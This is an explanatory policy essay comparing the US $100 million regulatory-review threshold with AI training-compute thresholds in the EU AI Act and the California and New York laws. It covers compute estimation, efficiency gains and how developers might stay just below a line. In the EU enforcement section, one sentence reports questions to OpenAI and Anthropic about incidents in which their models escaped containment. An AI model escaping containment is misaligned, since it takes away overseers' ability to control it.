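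Acs and Cameron reasonably conclude that they found no clear evidence of avoidance, but this isn't evidence that avoidance doesn't happen. They compare agencies that OIRA reviewed more with agencies it reviewed less, so they could miss a habit common to all of them. They also call their counts a "coarse metric", because a $500 million rule and a $300 million rule each count once. Like *OIRA Avoidance*, they use the agencies' labels rather than the dollar estimates behind them, so neither study can test for bunching just below $100 million.

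Nou and Stiglitz studied nearly 20 years of rules from the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and found that agencies increasingly combine several subjects in one rule. This is only indirect evidence on splitting, but if agencies were increasingly splitting rules to get below $100 million, the trend would probably go the other way. The finding doesn't rule out splitting in particular cases, since an agency could combine its minor rules and still break up an expensive one. Combining can also make review harder, because OIRA has more to read in a single draft.

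Combining several subjects in one rule also makes counts of rules less reliable, because an agency that puts three subjects into one rule hasn't regulated any less than one that writes three rules.

Mendelson and Wiener summarize legal scholar Connor Raso's research on whether agencies avoid other legal duties. In a 2010 article, Raso found little sign that agencies use guidance to avoid taking public comments on a rule, and he thought critics had generalized from a few bad cases. He found more avoidance in an unpublished 2013 study of two laws that require extra analysis, one for rules that affect small businesses and the other for rules that impose large costs on companies or on state and local governments. Agencies tended to avoid the analysis when they were unlikely to lose a lawsuit over it, for example because the law gave them many grounds for opting out.

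Courts enforce those duties, and OIRA's review works differently, so the result may not apply to OIRA's review. But it suggests that agencies respond to the likelihood and consequences of getting caught.

### Why repeated dealings discourage false labels

Mendelson and Wiener build on the same idea. An agency sends rules to OIRA year after year, often to the same staff, and needs their cooperation on all of them. If OIRA catches a false label, it can demand more information about the agency's later rules or review them more slowly. An agency that thinks ahead may decide that avoiding one analysis isn't worth that risk.

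They consider splitting a rule especially unpromising. OIRA would probably notice two similar rules arriving together, and a company that disliked them could point out the connection. OIRA could then treat the pieces as one large rule. The agency would also have to prepare several proposals instead of one, and might break up a political compromise that depended on keeping everything in one package. OIRA might still review the pieces for some other reason.

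An understated cost is harder to spot because someone has to examine the details. But OIRA can still overrule the label and ask for a review of the rule's actual cost after it takes effect. If an agency's "small" rules keep turning out to be large, OIRA will start to distrust its estimates.

OIRA appears to have used this kind of leverage in at least one case. EPA agreed for a time to send it every rule with an effect above $25 million, a quarter of the official threshold, partly to discourage splitting. The agreement suggests that OIRA saw splitting as a real risk and could act against it without a new order from the president.

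Mendelson and Wiener, however, call their views on which tactics will work conjectures, and take no position on whether avoidance is a serious problem. Repeated dealings with agencies protect OIRA only if it has time to look for avoidance. When *OIRA Avoidance* appeared, 22 staff were reviewing about 600 rules a year, or roughly one every two weeks each. Graham and Broughel say that OIRA's total staff had fallen to 38 by the end of 2013. An office that can barely keep up with the rules it receives is unlikely to spend much time looking for rules that agencies didn't submit.

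OIRA has little regular contact with an agency's lawyers when they settle a lawsuit or decide whom to prosecute, and Mendelson and Wiener think policies made in those ways are more likely to escape its review. Cracking down on false labels could push agencies toward these tactics. For this reason, and because enforcement costs money, Mendelson and Wiener think the best policy would probably tolerate some avoidance. If OIRA would need three more analysts to catch one mislabelled $105 million rule a year, the analysts could probably do more good elsewhere.

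### When misclassification is most likely

The evidence doesn't support a figure for how often agencies misclassify rules on purpose, though it is more informative about the circumstances in which they might.

Whether an agency misclassifies a rule seems to depend mostly on the chance of being caught and punished. Raso's work on the two analysis laws and Arbuckle's recollection that agencies guarded their credibility with OIRA both suggest this. Misclassifying a large rule with angry opponents is hard to get away with, as the Department of Agriculture found with its meat-labeling rule. It is easier with obscure rules from agencies that OIRA rarely checks, which are also the rules researchers are least likely to hear about.

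Agencies have more room to avoid review under a vague test than under a numeric one. Katzen's disputes were mostly about whether a rule was significant for reasons other than cost, and so was the complaint about the 2011 labor-law rule. An agency can interpret a word like "novel" in its own favor without giving a figure that someone might later prove false. It has similar room under a dollar threshold when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the line, as with a rule that might cost $80 million or $130 million. But if every reasonable estimate is above $300 million, the agency would have to lie to put the rule below the $100 million threshold.

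An agency also gains more from a low estimate when review depends on the estimate alone. Since 1993, a low estimate has not been enough to keep a rule away from OIRA, so an agency that wants to avoid review entirely has to get OIRA to accept several judgments, including the size of the estimate.

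## Measuring a rule's cost in dollars and a model's training in operations

An agency can slightly adjust its estimate of a rule's cost without lying, because the estimate is a forecast of how other people will behave. Training compute, by contrast, is a record of the operations a developer's own computers performed.

Suppose an agency wants 40,000 small factories to inspect a machine every month. If an inspection takes four hours and labor costs $50 an hour, the rule costs $96 million a year. If each inspection takes fifteen minutes longer, the rule costs $102 million. The agency must also decide whether to leave out factories that already inspect monthly, and estimate how many will buy automatic sensors instead. Reasonable analysts could make these choices differently, and an agency that always chose the option with the lower cost could end up well below $100 million using only defensible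 assumptions.

A rule's true cost may stay unknown even after the rule takes effect, because an evaluator would need to know what the factories would have done without it. A developer can calculate its training compute from its logs on the day a run ends. A law that requires notice before the run also has to rely on a forecast, but the developer is predicting its own behavior and will know within months whether it was right.

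Outsiders can usually dispute a cost estimate more easily than a compute count. Anyone can read a proposed rule and argue that the inspections will take five hours, but few people outside a company know how many chips it used to train a model, or for how long. A regulator that can see the logs can check a compute count much more reliably than OIRA can check a cost estimate. Without them, it has little to rely on except the developer's word.

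### Two ways to estimate training compute

The simpler method needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data. Developers measure data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the next token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the 10^26 line.

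This is an approximation, and small errors matter close to the line. The formula leaves out some of the work of relating distant parts of a long text to one another, and an omission of 5% would be enough to put this model over. The model would also be over if the developer had rounded 420 billion parameters down to "400 billion", because the total would then be 1.008 × 10^26.

A much bigger mistake is possible with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the model's parameters on each token, because the formula should count only the parameters in use. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses 100 billion on each token, and the developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens. Training takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Someone who put all 2 trillion parameters into the formula would get 4.8 × 10^26 and wrongly conclude that the model was far above the line.

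The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve on training. It is always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from one another and sometimes break down. Take 32,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). At 40% utilization they perform about 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. A slightly different assumption about utilization moves the same run across the line:

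| Assumed utilization | Training compute (FLOP) | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 8.7 × 10^25 | Below 10^26 |
| 40% | 9.95 × 10^25 | Just below |
| 45% | 1.12 × 10^26 | Above |

An outsider who knew the number of chips and the dates of the run would still not know whether the law applied. Many chips have a peak speed about twice as high when they use less precise numbers, so assuming the wrong number format can also make an estimate of training operations wrong by a factor of two.

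The developer can remove most of this doubt with its own logs, which record the model's size and the number of tokens it processed. It can then use the formula or measure utilization directly. The remaining uncertainty is mostly the legal question of which work to count.

There is no standard method for measuring training compute. Heim and Koessler suggest following guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but they don't think the details are critical when the compute behind the largest runs quadruples every year. That is reasonable for a run of 3 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^26 FLOP, because no sensible method would change whether it crosses the threshold. But the choice of method could decide the result for a run that a developer plans to end at 9.8 × 10^25. If lawmakers are worried about avoidance, they care about runs like that, so the law should name a method.

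### Why a developer is more likely to shorten a run than misreport it

Misclassification is easier with dollars than with operations, unless the law is vague about which operations to count. The agency can bring the inspection rule from $102 million down to $96 million on paper just by claiming that an inspection takes four hours. A developer whose run took 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP would have to hide more than a tenth of the work to get under the threshold, by altering its logs or leaving out part of the run. Its engineers, cloud provider and electricity bills could all provide evidence against it. An investigator could also prove the count false, whereas an optimistic guess about factory inspections is hard to call a lie.

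It is easier to actually reduce a model's training compute than a rule's cost. To cut the true cost, an agency would have to give up some of the policy, perhaps by requiring inspections only every two months, and the result would still depend on what the factories did. A developer can decide how long to train. At 45% utilization, the 32,000 chips would cross 10^26 FLOP on the 81st day, so the developer could stop on the 80th. It would probably plan this from the start, because developers usually make smaller adjustments to the parameters as a run nears its end, and an abrupt stop would lose some of the benefit. It could also train a slightly smaller model. Whether either is worthwhile depends on how burdensome the duties above the threshold are.

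### How inflation and better training methods move a fixed line

Inflation makes a fixed dollar threshold stricter over time. US consumer prices have more than doubled since 1993, so a rule that would have cost $50 million a year then would cost more than $100 million today, with the same real burden.

A fixed compute threshold exempts increasingly capable models over time, because better algorithms and data reduce the compute developers need to reach a given level of capability. If that amount halves every year, a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP next year will be about as capable as one trained with 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP this year. Lawmakers who chose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP because of what models trained with that much compute could do would then miss some models with the same abilities.

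At the same time, more models exceed the compute threshold because developers keep using more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year, and says the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more models every year, even as the models it leaves out become more capable.

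Estimates of how fast the required compute is falling vary widely. The safety report cites a 2024 estimate of two- to sixfold a year. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research group Epoch AI, collects estimates that run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Ho's own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold, though he says his estimate could change from day to day. The rate is hard to measure because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks soon become too easy to track progress.

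Researchers also measure different kinds of progress. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that better algorithms alone improve training efficiency about 1.6-fold a year, with data and model size held fixed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better models improved it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. These runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the US threshold, and Patel and Han think careful data selection may matter less for large models.

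The highest figures are for catching up to capabilities that other models have already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, covers models released from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the results are averaged. Catching up is easier than pushing ahead, partly because a developer can train its model on the output of a stronger one. But the catch-up rate is the relevant one for a threshold, because it determines how soon a developer below the line can reproduce what once required crossing it.

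The last column of the table shows how long it would take, under each estimate, for a capability that now needs 10^26 FLOP to need only 10^25.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 4.9 years |
| Patel and Han | 1.9-fold | 3.6 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 3.3 years to 15 months |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (2- to 50-fold) | 1 year (3.3 years to 7 months) |
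| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 10 to 7 months |

I wouldn't rely much on any single row. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also reports a median of about tenfold, but its individual results range from 2-fold to 400-fold, and it calls the method "quite unreliable".

The gain may also depend on the size of the run. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a decade of better algorithms cut the compute needed for large runs about 3,360-fold, but perhaps only 20-fold for runs of 10^16 FLOP. Most of the improvement came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. If that pattern continues, developers close to a threshold gain more from better methods than small developers do. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so applying the results to a run of 10^26 FLOP means extrapolating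 by a factor of about 100 million.

A recent commercial example suggests that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance can fall quickly. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that Magic, a small AI company, matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic's training run used around half as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020 and cost about $500,000. The comparison is between base models, which have been through only pretraining, the main stage in which they learn to predict text. Magic scored them by their loss on unseen text. Its compute advantage over the DeepSeek model ranged from 21-fold on mathematics papers to 127-fold on worked mathematics problems. The fiftyfold figure applies to the subjects Magic prioritized, and its model did worse than the best open models on subjects it had neglected, such as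 local news.

### What OpenAI's loss figures add

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave outsiders their first series of pretraining losses for the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Ordinary scaling laws would predict a slowdown, because each further improvement in loss takes a larger increase in compute.

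These figures don't translate directly into a rate of drift. Loss can fall because a developer trains with more compute or because it trains more efficiently, and only greater efficiency makes models below a fixed compute threshold more capable. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and ran several larger training runs in quick succession. If so, part of the acceleration came from OpenAI making up for that delay.

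The acceleration is still a reason to distrust efficiency estimates that end in 2025. If better methods account for even a moderate part of it, the compute needed for a given capability is now falling faster than those estimates imply. To check this, a regulator would need to know both the training compute and the loss for each of OpenAI's models.

### The argument over compute as a proxy for risk

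Heim and Koessler accept that other measures track risk better, including direct estimates of risk, tests of what a model can do, and "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. But regulators can't easily measure any of these before a model exists, so Heim and Koessler prefer compute as a first filter.

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at Cohere, a language model developer. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presents her case to policymakers. Better data, new designs and improvements after pretraining can all make a model more capable without much more compute. Risk also depends on what is in the training data and how people use the model. Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with medical ones such as low birth weight, which researchers have clearly linked to harm.

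Hooker's most striking evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many. But the legal thresholds are set in operations, not parameters. Meta trained the Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion, so the formula gives about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon, a roughly fivefold gap. The model with less compute still performed better, which supports Hooker's point, but less strongly than the parameter counts suggest. Both models were also well below 10^25 FLOP, so the comparison is weak evidence about models near the legal thresholds.

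Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what the thresholds are for. If compute only decides which models get a closer look, the developer of a harmless model above the line has to do some tests and paperwork. This answers the complaint that thresholds catch too much, but not the complaint that they catch too little, because a dangerous model below the line wouldn't be given the tests that would reveal the danger.

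Most of what has happened since 2024 strengthens that second complaint. When Heim and Koessler wrote, training after pretraining usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining itself, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Developers have since learned to train models to reason through problems at length, mostly with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training reinforces the successful ones. An essay by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. The extra training likely took less than 10% of the original pretraining compute, yet the score on a set of hard science questions rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1 spent longer thinking about each question. The same amount of extra pretraining would have made almost no difference.

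OpenAI's loss record shows the same thing over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the models plainly did. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability.

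Reasoning training is less of a problem for compute thresholds if the law counts it. Epoch AI found that the compute developers use for it was growing tenfold every three to five months. As reasoning training becomes a large part of total training compute, it will push more models over the threshold.

Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", and the student can be far more capable than its own training compute would suggest. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. If a law counts only the student's training, a developer could keep a very capable model well below the threshold. No count of training compute includes the tools that people later attach to a model, such as web search or a place to run code, which can make it much more useful and more dangerous.

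One of Cohere's objections is now out of date. In July 2024 it said that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds, so they would miss present-day risks. The largest training runs have since passed even the US threshold, and the thresholds now apply to real products.

Large training runs are still worthwhile despite efficiency gains. Magic used its better methods to train a model with ten times more compute, and says it will keep scaling up. Developers who find more efficient methods generally go on to use them in larger runs, which is why Epoch AI still expects the most advanced capabilities to appear where spending on compute is highest. Compute is therefore a good way to identify frontier models, but a poor way to show that every model below the threshold is safe, and it becomes less reliable for that purpose as methods improve.

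### How to update a compute threshold

Governments can correct a dollar threshold for inflation with an official price index. Biden's short-lived increase to $200 million roughly restored the threshold to its 1993 value, and his order required OIRA to adjust the threshold every three years for growth in the economy.

Nobody publishes a comparable index for training efficiency, and estimates of its growth range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, so lawmakers would be unwise to write an adjustment formula into the law. They would also have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler give better training methods as a reason to lower it and evidence that the covered models pose little risk as a reason to raise it. They also cite the falling cost of computing as a reason to raise it, because it brings smaller developers within reach of a fixed threshold.

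Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If lawmakers want it to cover only the few largest models, it should rise as the largest training runs grow. If those runs grow fivefold a year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would rise to 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. If lawmakers want it to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, it should fall as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the threshold would fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 over the same period. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of more than 200, so no single number could serve both purposes for long.

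A workable arrangement would let a regulator change the threshold on a fixed schedule, perhaps once a year, after testing some models trained well below it. If those models can already do what lawmakers feared from models above the threshold, it is too high. The regulator wouldn't have to settle how fast efficiency is improving, and the tests would pick up gains from reasoning training and distillation that estimates based on pretraining miss.

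Pretraining loss could also help. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and stay within them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss would automatically account for more efficient pretraining. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. According to Lorica, Anthropic also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

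Loss is also easier to manipulate than a count of operations. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its measured loss is infinite and it would comply with any minimum on loss. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss as one part of a wider agreement. For a legal threshold, loss seems more useful as evidence about when to move the compute line than as a replacement for it, especially since companies split text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

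## What current AI laws count and who decides that a model is covered

Developers decide first whether a compute threshold applies to them, much as US agencies decide first whether the $100 million line applies to their rules. Under the EU's AI Act, a regulator can disagree and apply the rules to a model trained with less compute than the threshold. California and New York wrote the threshold into their definitions of a covered model, so their laws don't apply to a model below it, however capable it is.

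The table compares the three laws as they stood in early December 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| What it attaches to | The model | The model, and through it the developer | The model, and through it the developer |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report incidents | Publish a transparency report, report incidents within 15 days; developers with over $500 million in revenue also publish a safety framework | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report incidents |
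| Who classifies first | The developer, which must notify within two weeks | The developer, with no separate notice to the state | The developer; large ones register with the state |
| Can an authority reach a model below the line? | Yes, by designating it | No | No, though a state office can write rules to implement the law |
| Penalty for a wrong classification | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None as such; up to $1 million for each duty a large developer then breaks | None as such; up to $1 million for a first violation |
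| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

### The EU's number is a presumption

The AI Act covers all general-purpose models, meaning broadly capable ones like those behind chatbots, and adds duties for models with systemic risk. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the EU's executive body, describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models and able to have a significant impact on the EU market. Every provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market, must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

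*Article 51* separates the two groups by "high impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines elsewhere as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, which people often treat as the boundary, only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities. A model trained with less isn't presumed to lack them, so if tests show that a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, it meets the condition and its provider must notify the European Commission.

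But a provider in that position has little reason to look for proof that the heavier duties apply to it, so most will probably rely on the compute threshold.

*Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify, starting when the model meets the condition or when it becomes known that it will, whichever comes first. For compute, that knowledge should nearly always come first. *Recital 112*, part of the Act's explanatory text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the compute in advance. A developer that commits on March 1 to a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore notify by March 15, even if training doesn't start until June.

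Early notice gives the Commission a record of the developer's plans. If a provider notifies the Commission of a 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP run and later reports that it ended at 9.8 × 10^24, the Commission can ask why. But a developer that plans from the start to stop at 9.8 × 10^24 doesn't have to notify the Commission, unless it expects the model to have high-impact capabilities anyway.

A provider whose model is above the threshold may also argue, along with its notification, that the model's "specific characteristics" mean it does not present systemic risks. Article 52 treats this as exceptional and puts the burden on the provider. The Commission must reject arguments that the provider doesn't sufficiently substantiate. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the argument has to rest on what the model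 can do.

This right of reply gives the developer of a large but harmless model an alternative to cutting its run short. Providers may also use it much more often than the drafters expected. The largest runs now exceed 10^26 FLOP, so a new model trained with 2 × 10^25 may be well behind the most advanced ones, and its provider can reasonably say so. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. If twenty of their providers contested the presumption, the Commission would have to settle twenty technical disputes, most of them about models that cause little concern.

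### How the Commission can reach a smaller model

Under the Act, the Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of independent scientists. To do so, it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities.

Annex XIII of the Act and the European Commission's *Recital 111* set out what the Commission should consider. The criteria include:

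- the size and quality of the training data;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, with biological sequences as one example;
- its results on benchmarks, its autonomy, and the tools it has access to;
- how many businesses and other users it has.

Only the criterion on business users includes a number. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

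Several of these criteria cover things that training compute doesn't measure. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to distill a small model from a much larger one. The small model scores almost as well as the larger one, can search the web and run code, and has 15,000 business customers. Its training used only a fifth of the compute needed for the presumption, but the Commission would have a good case for designating it.

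A provider with new and detailed reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, and can ask again six months after a refusal. The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk. The list could help with enforcement, since a company on it has an incentive to point out that a rival's similar model is missing.

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A provider that counted its compute carefully and still got the wrong answer should therefore escape a fine. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though it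 describes informal "compliance dialogues" as its first choice.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since August 2, 2026. It appointed the scientific panel in June. The panel was still scoping its initial work in late November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, but had already contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped containment.

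The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, inferred from these requests that the office now expects providers to have checked whether they meet the systemic-risk criteria. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which matter because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a run passed the threshold.

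The Commission is still badly placed to find a model that its provider hasn't reported. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In November, several civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including claims about compute, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

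### Whether the EU will move its line

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Among other changes, this regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. The amendments did not change the rules for classifying models. Articles 51 and 52 show no changes in the Commission's consolidated text of July 27, 2026, and the compute threshold is still 10^25 floating-point operations.

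The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. Article 51 lets it do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, and requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons.

So far, the pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.

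The same note gave a low priority to further work on the criteria for systemic risk. But those criteria would matter more if the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Designation would then be its main way of covering a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and vague criteria would make each designation slower to justify and easier to contest.

### California and New York fix the number in the definition

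California's SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or who has begun training one and "intends to use" that much compute, so a developer can be covered from the first day of a training run.

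Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a frontier model, covering such things as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents. A "large" frontier developer, with revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize its risk assessments. The compute threshold applies to each model separately, so a large developer can have one model that the law covers and another, trained with less compute, that it doesn't. The state encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but doesn't require it.

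An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The bill's sponsors removed that power and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold to address opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

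If the department recommends a new threshold in January 2027 and the legislature passes it that fall, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. Because training runs keep growing, the department would have to predict how large frontier runs will be by then.

SB 53 has no specific penalty for misclassifying a model. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) lists what a large frontier developer can be fined for: failing to publish a required document, making a forbidden false statement, failing to report an incident, or not following its own framework. A large developer that wrongly put a model at 9.5 × 10^25 operations would probably break at least one of these rules, because it wouldn't publish the transparency report. The attorney general would have to sue, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version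 of the bill. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year, compared with 3% in the EU.

The clause doesn't mention frontier developers below the revenue line, so it sets no fine if they ignore their duties under the law.

New York's RAISE Act initially differed from California's law but has moved closer to it. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026. Like California's law, it sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. A company that only uses, hosts or builds on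 someone else's model is not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The main difference for classification is that New York has a dedicated regulator. The act creates an office with rulemaking power in the state's Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That power covers rules that implement the act (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). The office could presumably specify how developers should count operations, but it probably couldn't lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25, because the statute sets it.

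New York has also opened registration for large frontier developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The register shows which developers consider themselves covered, so the office can look for others that should have registered. But registration applies to developers rather than individual models, so a company that registers because of its flagship model can still treat its next model as exempt.

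Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's sponsors dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 to win support. An audit could expose a false compute count, but a company that has wrongly put all of its models below the line won't consider itself a large frontier developer and so won't hire an auditor.

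### Earlier US rules and the proposals in Congress

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI. The order required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. The Commerce Department could replace both numbers with its own technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

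A second, lower threshold for a dangerous subject gives developers the same certainty as a single threshold, and it covers some small models that a single threshold would not. It also adds a definition that developers can dispute. If 45% of a model's training data is biological, a developer could say that the data is not "primarily" biological and that the higher threshold applies.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. (The Assembly committee's later analysis mistakenly gives the compute threshold in operations "per second".) A state board could have updated the definition by regulation. A covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have counted as a new covered model.

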